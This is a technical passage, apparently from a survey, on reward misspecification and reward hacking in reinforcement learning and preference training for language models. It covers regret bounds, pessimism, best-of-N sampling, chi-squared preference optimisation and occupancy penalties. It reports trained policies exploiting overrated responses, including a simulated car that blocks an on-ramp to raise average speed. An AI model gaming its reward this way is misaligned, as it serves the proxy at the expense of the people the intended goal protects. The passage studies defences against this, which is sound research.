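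The proof constructs the reward by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the intended reward. The smaller the copy's scale, the less information the constructed reward carries about the intended one. Because the noise is independent of the intended reward, its effect on the agent averages out, while the copy pushes the agent in the right direction. Intended reward must therefore rise when λ first moves away from zero. The theorem shows only that some helpful reward exists, not that the designer's reward is one. A reward that correlates negatively with the intended reward across the starting policies would do harm from the first step.

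In the running example the correlation is strongly positive. Starting from the reference policy, the same penalised objective gives these results:

| Pressure λ | Probability of D | Specified reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.616 | 0.607 |
| 11 | 6.1% | 0.748 | 0.687 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.861 | 0.518 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.960 | 0.158 |

At a pressure of 11, the policy gains 0.19 in intended reward over the reference, even though the specified reward is catastrophic in the sense of Cross and colleagues. At higher pressures, the gain quickly disappears. Limiting optimisation can therefore preserve a gain that full optimisation would eliminate. This can be done with a penalty like this one, by early stopping, or by choosing at random among good actions, as a "quantilizer" does. But the best pressure depends on the last column of the table, which a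 designer who has only the specified reward cannot see.

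## From average reward error to regret: coverage and pessimism

A designer who can't see the intended reward may still know roughly how accurate the specified reward is, and several theorems use this to bound regret. The bound is simple when the accuracy holds for every response, but harder to derive when it holds only on average.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the specified reward R̂, and let π* be any comparison policy. The regret of π̂ in intended reward R is the sum of three terms:

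- the error on the comparison policy, J(π*, R) − J(π*, R̂);
- the gap in specified reward, J(π*, R̂) − J(π̂, R̂);
- the error on the trained policy, J(π̂, R̂) − J(π̂, R).

The gap in specified reward is at most zero, because π̂ maximises that reward. If the specified reward is wrong by at most ε everywhere, regret is therefore at most 2ε, or 2ε + α if training ends α short of the highest specified reward.

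No smaller constant is possible. Suppose two responses have intended rewards of 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, and the specified reward scores both at 0.5. Breaking the tie in favor of the second response gives a regret of exactly 2ε.

### Errors that are small on average

A designer can more plausibly hope for a small mean squared error under the reference policy π₀, because that is roughly what fitting a reward model to the reference policy's responses achieves. Write e(a) for the error on response a, and m for the average of e(a)² under π₀. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

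|J(π, R̂) − J(π, R)| ≤ Σ π(a) · |e(a)|
= Σ [π(a)/√π₀(a)] · [√π₀(a) · |e(a)|]
≤ √(Σ π(a)²/π₀(a)) · √(Σ π₀(a) · e(a)²)
= √(C(π) · m).

A policy's specified reward differs from its intended reward by at most √(C(π)m), where C(π) is the policy's coverage coefficient and m is the mean squared error, which is 0.001 in the example. Subtracting this bound from the specified reward gives a lower bound on the intended reward.

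| Policy | Coverage | Error bound | Specified reward | Floor | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Always A | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Always B | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Always C | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Always D | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bound is exact for the policy that always answers D, because all of the reward error is on that one rare response. It is loose for the other policies because it must also hold when the error is on the responses they favour.

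Plain maximisation picks the policy with the highest specified reward, which is to always answer D. Its regret bound against always answering C is the sum of the two policies' error bounds, 0.10 for C and 1.00 for the trained policy, D. This total of 1.10 is uninformative, because regret can't exceed 1 when rewards range from 0 to 1. Maximisation favours overrated responses, so the bound has to allow for the worst coverage of any policy that training might select.

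Pessimism picks the policy with the highest floor. For its choice π̂ and any comparison policy π*,

J(π̂, R) ≥ J(π̂, R̂) − √(C(π̂) · m)
≥ J(π*, R̂) − √(C(π*) · m)
≥ J(π*, R) − 2√(C(π*) · m).

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of the selected policy. That policy's regret is at most 2√(C(π*) · m), which is 0.20 relative to always answering C and 0.06 relative to the reference policy. Both bounds hold at the same time, so the designer doesn't need to choose the comparison policy in advance.

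Among the policies in the table, pessimism selects the one that always answers C. If mixing responses is also allowed, the selected policy answers C about 97 per cent of the time and D about 3 per cent, with a floor of 0.704 and an intended reward of 0.776. D is then thirty times as common as under the reference policy, but the harm is limited.

But pessimism requires a value for m. The designer who scored 100 reference responses by hand and found no errors can be 95 per cent confident only that the specified reward is wrong on less than about 3 per cent of responses, so m could be as high as 0.03. The floor for always answering C then falls to 0.25, below the reference policy's 0.33, and pessimism gives the designer little reason to move away from the reference policy.

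### A limit for every algorithm

Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on best-of-N sampling, prove that no algorithm can do much better than this. They consider any procedure that can sample from the reference policy, see the probability of each sample and query the specified reward. For any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible, there are an intended reward and a specified reward with mean squared error m, and a comparison policy with coverage at most C, such that the procedure's regret is at least

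¼ · √(C · m).

An example with two responses shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reference policy gives a rare response with probability 1/C and a common one otherwise, and the specified reward scores them equally. The rare response's intended reward could be √(C · m) higher or lower than its score, and the mean squared error would still be (1/C) · (C · m) = m. An algorithm that gives the rare response with probability p has a regret of (1 − p) · √(C · m) if the response is better than its score, and p · √(C · m) if it is worse. The algorithm cannot tell which case it is in, and in one of them its regret is at least half of √(C · m).

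Neither more computation nor a better optimiser can overcome this limit. The remaining options are a more accurate reward, a reference policy that gives good responses more often, or more assumptions about where the errors lie. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds can overstate the regret for a particular reward model.

### Best-of-N sampling

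Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest specified reward. It requires no training, and developers use it widely. It also limits optimisation automatically, because a response can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so its probability is at most N times its reference probability. The coverage coefficient of best-of-N is therefore at most N, and its expected specified reward differs from its expected true reward by at most √(N · m).

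In the running example, best-of-N returns D whenever D appears in the sample.

| N | Chance of returning D | Specified reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.93 | 0.29 |

Intended reward peaks near N = 30, where the sample nearly always includes a C and rarely includes a D. Beyond that, extra draws mostly raise the chance of including a D.

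Huang and colleagues turn this trade-off into a theorem. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and N is at least a constant times C(π*) · ln(1/√m). Then the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

C(π*) · ln(1/√m) / N + √(N · m).

The first part falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as one from the comparison policy. The second part is the error bound just derived. With the best N, the regret bound is of order (C(π*) · m)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with (C(π*) · m)^(1/2) for pessimism. If the mean squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound for best-of-N shrinks by a factor of 10 and the bound for pessimism by a factor of about 32.

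They also prove that the weakness is inherent to best-of-N. On some problems with nearly constant coverage, its regret grows like √(N · m), and for every N there is a problem on which the regret is at least of order m^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Raising N to find better responses also loosens the only limit on optimisation.

Best-of-N does better if the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, C∞, is small, and not just the average ratio. Choosing N near C∞ · ln(1/√m) then restores the square-root rate, up to a logarithm. For a policy that always gives the same response, the largest and average ratios are equal. Always answering C has a ratio of 10.1, so the formula gives an N of about 35, very close to the actual peak. A designer would still need to know both m and the coverage of a good policy to calculate this N.

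### Pessimism by rejection sampling

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. N sets only the amount of computation, and a second parameter, β, controls the pessimism. The target policy maximises specified reward minus (β/2) · C(π), a chi-squared penalty up to a constant. This policy has the form

π(a) = π₀(a) · max{0, (R̂(a) − λ)/β},

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below the threshold get no probability. Above it, the boost is proportional to the excess score, whereas a KL penalty makes the boost exponential in the score.

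The penalty does the work of the explicit floor. The gap in specified reward between the comparison policy and the target policy is now at most (β/2) · [C(π*) − C(π̂)]. Adding the two error bounds gives

regret ≤ √(C(π*) · m) + (β/2) · C(π*) + [√(C(π̂) · m) − (β/2) · C(π̂)].

The expression in square brackets is at most m/(2β), whatever the coverage of π̂, because the penalty grows linearly with coverage while the error bound grows only as its square root. Setting β = √(m/C(π*)) makes the total 2√(C(π*) · m), the same as before. A KL penalty grows too slowly with coverage to bound the bracketed expression this way.

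The algorithm samples from this policy without any training:

1. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them and uses the scores to estimate λ.
2. It goes through N reference responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to max{0, R̂(a) − λ}, scaled so that a response with the highest possible score is always accepted.
3. It returns the first accepted response, or an ordinary reference response if it accepts none.

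In the example, the recommended β is about 0.01 and λ is about 0.70. The algorithm rejects every A and B, accepts a C about a third of the time and accepts every D. It takes about 30 draws on average to accept one, and about 3 per cent of those accepted are D. Intended reward stays at 0.776 as N grows, whereas under best-of-N it approaches zero.

The guarantee for the full algorithm is of the same order as the bound above, provided that N is at least about 1/β, up to logarithmic factors, which is around 100 samples in the example. Huang and colleagues show that on some problems no algorithm can reach the optimal regret with fewer than about 1/√m samples, which is 32 in the example. Simulating the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

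However, the guarantee protects against a large N but not against a poorly chosen β. If β is 0.001, the target policy answers D about 21 per cent of the time and earns 0.63. If β is 0.0002 or below, it always answers D. The best β depends on m and the coverage of the comparison policy, and the designer may not know either.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, using several small language models and four reward models. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly sampled from them. The table gives results for the language model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers, with standard errors of about 2.

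| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +53.2 | +63.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers than ordinary sampling, and pessimism turned that loss into a small gain. With the strongest, pessimism lost a good part of the available improvement. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern on the harder MATH problems, where the change was +10.3 with pessimism and −20.1 without it using OASST, and +91.4 with pessimism and +102.1 without it using ArmoRM.

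The comparison also somewhat favours pessimism, which used the best β for each case, while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N. With N tuned as well, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. The best policy can then spread its probability evenly over the correct answers, which makes the largest and average coverage ratios equal, so by their theorem a well-tuned best-of-N should do nearly as well as possible. On one GSM8K question they examined, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, and in such cases a larger N can only help. These results suggest that pessimism is a worthwhile safeguard when the reward model is poor or N is hard to tune.

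### Learning the reward from choices

So far we have taken m as given. When the specified reward comes from human choices, a theorem can bound m in terms of the number of choices if people choose as the theorem assumes. Errors in that assumption are a separate problem.

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward under which the observed choices are most probable. The fitted reward can be arbitrary where data are missing. If nobody has compared D with anything, the choices fit equally well whether D is worth 0 or 1. Pessimistic maximum likelihood therefore keeps every reward that explains the choices almost as well as the best one, then selects the policy whose lowest value over that set is highest. Only differences in reward can be inferred from choices, so the algorithm measures values relative to a baseline, such as always answering A. With plenty of data on the first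 three responses, it would pick C, because C is worth about 0.4 more than A, while D could be worth anything from 0.4 less to 0.6 more.

If the set contains the intended reward, the regret is at most the gap between the highest and lowest values of the *comparison* policy under rewards in the set. The reasoning is the same as before, with each policy's lowest value across the set as the lower bound.

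Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proposed an algorithm of this kind in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. According to a summary by Huang and colleagues (2024), regret falls as 1/√n with the number of choices n, times a factor that depends on d and on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Under plain training, the corresponding factor depends on the worst-covered policy. The assumption about features is restrictive, but it lets comparisons of common responses provide information about rare ones that share their features.

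Later algorithms allow more general rewards, but searching all the plausible ones is often computationally infeasible. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the hard boundary of the plausible set with a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood fit. Their method applies to multi-step tasks where people compare whole sequences of actions, and it also learns how the environment responds. It assumes that the candidate rewards and environment models include the true ones.

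In the resulting regret bound, the reward term depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy, but the environment term also includes the worst mismatch between the data and the policies that the algorithm tries. Covering one good policy therefore isn't quite enough, and the designer can't know the size of the mismatch before running the algorithm. Tasks with many steps are harder in general. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that data covering the best policy can be insufficient for efficient learning even if the learner has only four candidate value functions and one of them is correct.

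### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains a language model on choices, but without a separate reward model. It treats β · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] as the reward of response a and adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards best fit the choices. This is equivalent to fitting a reward and then training on it with a KL penalty, so DPO has the same weakness as that penalty.

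Huang and colleagues change one line of this method. In their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation, the implicit reward is

β · (π(a)/π₀(a) + ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]).

Making a response 100 times as likely as under the reference policy raises its implicit reward by 4.6β in DPO and by about 104β here. A given advantage in estimated reward therefore leads to a much smaller increase in probability. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula linking rewards to policies.

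The guarantee requires four assumptions. The compared responses must come from the reference policy, and people must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The class of policies must contain the one that is best for the intended reward under the combined chi-squared and KL penalty, which is the realisability assumption. Finally, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt must differ by at most some V. The designer can measure and enforce the limit V, but has no direct test of realisability. If rewards range from 0 to r, n choices and a well-chosen β then give, with probability 1 − δ, a regret of at most a constant times

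V · e^(2r) · √(C(π*) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The best β again depends on C(π*). A designer who doesn't know it can choose β from the other quantities, but the bound then contains C(π*) in place of its square root. For always answering C, that means a factor of 10.1 instead of 3.2.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the chi-squared method and DPO with four actions. A safe action has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare actions each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. With n samples, there is a fair chance that the data contain neither rare action, and the fitted reward may then mix them up. The chi-squared method gives the overrated action little probability, so its regret against the safe action is still about 1/√n. If β is 1/(2 ln n) or less, DPO gives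 that action so much probability that its regret doesn't shrink as n grows.

This example alone is not conclusive, because doubling β removes most of DPO's regret. With n = 10,000, raising β from 0.054 to 0.109 reduces the regret from 0.25 to about 0.01. But Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate problem in which DPO does badly at every β.

The factor e^(2r) is the most discouraging part of the guarantee. The number of choices needed grows as its square, e^(4r), which is about 55 for r = 1 and 485 million for r = 5, because the size of a reward difference is hard to estimate from near-unanimous choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the better response 99.3 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8 per cent when they differ by 6.

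Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, show that better data can remove this exponential dependence on the range of rewards. Their algorithms learn which response won and also receive an estimate of how much better it was, for example from ratings by another language model. The dependence disappears if these estimates are accurate, and the guarantee tolerates some noise in them. Accuracy is again measured on average under the policy that produced the data, and the guarantee still assumes realisability.

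### When no candidate reward is right

A neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent the intended reward at all. More data can then find the best candidate in the class, but that candidate is still wrong. Suppose its mean squared error is m. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a lower bound for this situation. The learner receives N noisy observations of the intended reward and may output any policy, including one that corresponds to no reward in its class. Even so, for every learner there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

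(1/48) · [√(C · m) + r · √(C · log₂|F| / N)].

Here C limits how poorly the data cover any policy, r is the range of rewards and |F| is the number of candidate rewards. Only the second term shrinks as data accumulate. Pessimistic learning achieves the same order under suitable conditions, so the bound can't be raised by more than a constant factor.

The proof uses two groups of prompts, each with two possible responses. In the first group, the candidate rewards can express which response is better, and the learner has to find out which it is from the data. In the second, every candidate reward scores the two responses equally, although one is slightly better. The second group has so many prompts that the learner sees too little data on each to work out the better response.

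With C = 10, m = 0.001, r = 1 and a million observations, the construction uses 43,000 such prompts. The first term then contributes a modest loss of at least 0.002, or about 0.018 with the sharper constant from the proof. Because the construction adds prompts as N grows, the theorem doesn't show that regret stays positive forever on a single fixed problem. On a fixed, finite set of prompts, a learner could eventually ignore its class and tabulate the better response to each one. But language models face new prompts all the time, so the growing construction is more relevant to them.

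In this construction, the best candidate's largest error on any single response is √(2 · C · m), or 0.14 with these numbers. The unavoidable regret is therefore of the same order as the simple 2ε bound. Poor coverage is harmful because the average error can be small even when the error on rare responses is large.

Some errors of this kind are harmless or removable. If a reward is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt, the best response doesn't change. But fitting raw scores can still lead to choosing the worse response, as an example from Lee and colleagues shows. The example has two prompts, and on both, one response is better than the other by an eighth of the reward range. Scores are much higher overall on the first prompt, where the data mostly contain the worse response, while the data for the second prompt mostly contain the better one. A model that can't represent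 the difference between prompts therefore rates the worse response higher, and more data only make this error more certain. Fitting the *differences* between scores for the same prompt cancels the offset and finds the better response with near certainty.

In a test with 1,000 prompts and rewards from three existing reward models, fitting differences reduced regret by 10 to 24 per cent when each training prompt had 512 scored responses. It had no clear advantage with few responses per prompt. In synthetic tests, fitting raw scores did better when the model was correct and informative comparisons were rare.

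Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner that keeps receiving noisy intended rewards for its own actions. They assume that some candidate reward is within ζ of the intended one on *every* action. Over T rounds, regret is at most of order

η · [d · ln(|F| · T/δ) + T · ζ²],

where d measures the complexity of the class and 1/η is the weight of the KL penalty. The average regret per round therefore levels off at order η · ζ², and more rounds don't reduce it. For tasks with H steps, the corresponding term is of order η · H³ · ζ².

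For small errors, η · ζ² is a better bound than 2ζ. With ζ = 0.05 and η = 10, the first is 0.025 and the second is 0.1. The error is squared because regret here is measured on the penalised objective, which is smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the reward moves the policy slightly and lowers the objective by even less. But the algorithm has to be run with the true value of ζ, or at least with several guesses, and the bound requires the reward to be accurate on every action, which the specified reward in the running example is not.

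Regret on the penalised objective is also measured against a policy that earns less. With η = 11, the policy that maximises this objective for the intended reward earns about 0.73 in the example, while always answering C earns 0.8. A learner with zero regret by this measure would therefore still earn about 0.07 less than one that always answers C.

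## Staying close to a trusted policy

The regret bounds so far compare the trained policy with a better one, but a designer who already has a tolerable policy may care more about not making it worse. The usual approach is to train on the specified reward minus a penalty for moving away from this reference policy. How much the penalty protects the intended reward depends on what it measures.

### A bound from correlation

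Laidlaw and colleagues begin with how people specify rewards. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a number that rises and falls with the objective. One of their test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed seems a sensible reward there because, when people drive, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a car trained to maximise average speed learned to stop on the on-ramp and block everyone behind it, so that highway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. Commute times on the ramp grew without limit.

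They call a specified reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the intended reward is r, with r above zero, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less intended reward than the reference policy does. The two rewards may differ by any amount on state-action pairs that the reference policy rarely visits. Reward models fit the definition too, because if a model's mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the intended reward, its correlation with the intended reward is at least 1 − ε. In the four-response example, this lower bound is 0.945 and the actual correlation is 0.972.

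Write Δ for the change in intended reward when π replaces the reference policy π₀, and Δ̂ for the change in specified reward. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The theorem is

Δ/σ ≥ (1/r) · [Δ̂/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof has four steps.

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy.
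2. Split the rescaled specified reward into r times the rescaled intended reward, plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
3. A new policy can raise the mean of the remainder by going where the specified reward is too generous. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that mean can reach at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).
4. Any further rise in specified reward must come from the intended reward, and dividing by r gives the bound.

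The new policy must also avoid state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, since the correlation contains no information about them.

| Policy | χ² | Change in specified reward | Guaranteed change in intended reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 9.1 | +0.30 | at least +0.21 | +0.30 |
| Always D | 999 | +0.50 | at least −0.51 | −0.50 |

Removing the constants from the bound leaves a training objective:

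J(π, R̂) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ̂ · √(1 − r²).

In the example, λ is 0.031, almost equal to the weight of 0.032 that the coverage bound put on √C(π). The policy that maximises the objective is therefore almost the same as the pessimistic one, which answers D about 3 per cent of the time. Its guaranteed gain over the reference policy is 0.22, and its actual gain is 0.28.

### Preventing losses without promising gains

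The reference policy's bound is zero, so the policy with the highest bound has a bound of at least zero, and its intended reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. But no policy is guaranteed to have a bound above zero.

For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy is better than the reference policy but the theorem can't certify the improvement. In the construction for r = 0.5, the reference policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time on two thirds of prompts. A good answer has an intended reward of 1 and a specified reward of 1, while a bad answer has an intended reward of −1 and a specified reward of 0. On the remaining third of prompts, the policy has no real choice, the intended reward is 0 and the specified reward is −1. Always giving the good answer raises intended reward by 0.67 and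 specified reward by 0.33, but the theorem guarantees only that intended reward falls by no more than 0.49. The theorem's lower bound on the change in intended reward is also negative for smaller shifts toward the good answer.

Here the specified reward ranks the answers to every prompt correctly. The correlation is low only because one kind of prompt gets lower scores overall, a difference the policy can't affect. So a low correlation can make the bound far too pessimistic. For every correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct the opposite case, an environment where the bound can be positive and maximising it gives the best policy for the intended reward. The designer therefore has to train a policy and then calculate whether its bound is above zero.

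The bound limits regret only if the designer knows how good the reference policy is. In the example, the reference policy falls 0.30 short of always answering C, so a guaranteed gain of 0.22 leaves a regret of at most about 0.09. But nobody could calculate the 0.30 without knowing the intended reward.

The correlation r is a harder problem, because λ depends on it. The designer can measure σ̂ from the specified reward alone, but estimating r requires intended rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. A hand-scored sample of 100 responses probably won't include D, in which case the sample correlation is exactly 1, which sets λ to zero and removes the penalty. Assuming a correlation of 0.999 instead of 0.972 is enough to make always answering D the best policy under the objective, though assuming 0.99 would still limit D to about 4 per cent.

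### Why small changes in action can be large changes in outcome

The standard penalty for language models compares the new policy's action probabilities with the reference policy's in each state the new policy visits. In a task with many steps, this penalty can stay small even when slight differences in actions add up to a large difference in outcomes. In the blood glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

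An impossibility theorem covers any penalty that increases with an *f*-divergence between action probabilities, a family that includes KL and chi-squared. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective but earns less intended reward.

The construction has a good state that the agent can leave at any step and a bad state that it can never leave. The specified reward is higher in the bad state than in the good one. It is correct in two other states, which the policy can't affect, and this keeps the correlation positive. Suppose r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, both rewards are always 1 or −1, and the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 per cent per step. A new policy that leaves with probability 2 per cent loses 0.083 in intended reward and gains as much in specified reward.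 Its average KL divergence in actions is only about 0.0003, so the KL penalty would need a weight of around 250 to cancel the gain. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the loss is the same but the necessary weight is about ten times larger, so no fixed weight works for every horizon.

The occupancy measure, by contrast, reflects that the agent spends a third less of its time in the good state. With γ = 0.99, the occupancy penalty is about 0.145, more than the 0.083 gain in specified reward, so the change lowers the objective.

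The two divergences are equal for a language model that writes one response to one prompt, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. For KL, they are also equal if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This equality no longer holds when the model uses tools or talks with a person over several turns, because the tool outputs or the person's replies also determine the next state.

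### Results in five environments

An occupancy penalty is harder to compute than an action penalty because there is no known formula for how often a neural network policy will visit each state. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, trains a second network to distinguish the learned policy's visits from the trusted policy's. If perfectly trained, this network outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to the estimated ratio from the reward at each step, updates the policy, and repeats.

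They tested it with five specified rewards that cause reward hacking. The traffic reward is average speed. In the pandemic simulator, where the agent sets lockdown levels, the specified reward leaves out political costs. In the glucose simulator, it favours saving money on insulin over the patient's health. A robot that waters tomatoes gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. A language model trains on a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the intended reward.

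The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs. For each kind of penalty, it shows the best result with either KL or chi-squared.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
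| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action | not run |

Policies trained without a penalty performed much worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalising actions prevented most of this drop in performance, but in the pandemic and glucose environments it produced essentially no improvement on the reference. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference in all four multi-step environments, and in the glucose environment it achieved about 86 per cent of the gain from training on the intended reward.

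Chi-squared did somewhat better than KL for the language model, scoring 16.94 against 16.81. It was also much easier to tune, beating the reference policy at coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. When another language model compared the responses with the reference policy's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of the time. Four of the KL runs did about as well, but one won only 12 per cent of the time.

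These results use the best coefficient for each method, and finding it required access to the intended reward. Performance depended heavily on the coefficient. In traffic, a chi-squared occupancy coefficient of 0.00004 gave −1.15, while a coefficient one quarter as large gave −54.35, nearly as bad as using no penalty.

A heavier penalty than necessary should still be safe, because a policy that exactly maximises the objective can't then do worse than the reference policy. In the glucose environment, the heaviest coefficient tested was 0.05, which equals the estimate of σ̂ and is large enough for the guarantee to hold at any correlation. The median result with the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs was −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. Either training missed the maximum by a wide margin or the estimated ratios were wrong. The theorem covers only the exact solution of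 the objective, and a real training run may end some distance from it.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

The correlation bound has to hold for every intended reward with the assumed correlation, so one can ask how bad the worst of them is. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate it exactly. With g = Δ̂/σ̂, the lowest possible value of Δ/σ is

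r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The policy's shift from the reference has size √χ². A part of size g lies in the direction of the specified reward, and the rest is orthogonal to it. The correlation between the two rewards determines how the intended reward changes with the first part. In the worst case, the intended reward falls as steeply as possible along the second part.

This formula raises the guaranteed gain for always answering C from 0.21 to 0.23. For always answering D it gives −0.499, which equals the actual loss, so D's intended reward is the worst that the correlation allows. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the new formula can guarantee a larger gain but can't identify any improvement that the old one would have missed.

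Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this worst case, an approach they call max-min optimisation. They also give the network that estimates occupancy ratios more thorough training, because they found that ORPO's policies still visited states the reference policy never reached. The next table shows their results for both methods, with the worst case measured in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy and the reference policy set at zero.

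| Environment | Reference, intended reward | ORPO, intended reward | Max-min, intended reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

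ORPO's worst cases in the traffic and pandemic environments are so extreme that they amount to no guarantee. Max-min optimisation improves the worst case in every environment, though it lowers the intended reward in three. All its worst cases are still below zero, the score for leaving the reference policy unchanged, so training again fell short of the maximum of its own objective. The worst cases also exclude trajectories that enter states the reference policy never reaches, where the intended reward could be arbitrarily low.

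Knowing more about the intended reward strengthens the guarantee. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars, with no negative weights. The worst case among rewards that fit this assumption was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, both above the reference policy. When they used the features of the intended reward, some of which the training hadn't included, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The positive guarantee therefore depends on listing the right features.

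They still need a value for r, and they say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the glucose environment. In the tomato environment, the reference policy's intended reward was 5.96, and training with r = 0.4 raised it to 8.24. Training with r = 0.7 gave only 0.16, and r = 0.1 gave 0.13, even though r = 0.1 is the most cautious of these assumptions and should have been safe according to the theory.

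### KL penalties and extreme errors

Most language-model training with a penalty still uses KL, which has an exact solution. We get the best policy by multiplying each reference probability by e^(R̂(a)/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one. The penalty coefficient β is one over the optimisation pressure used earlier, so a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference. In the running example, intended reward is 0.68 with β = 0.1 and 0.52 with β = 0.05. With β = 0.02 it is 0.004, because the policy answers D 99.6 per cent of the time.

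The problem with KL divergence is that it grows relatively little when a rare response becomes common. A KL limit just large enough to permit always answering C also lets a policy raise D to 43 per cent, scaling everything else down. The corresponding chi-squared limit would hold D to about 10 per cent.

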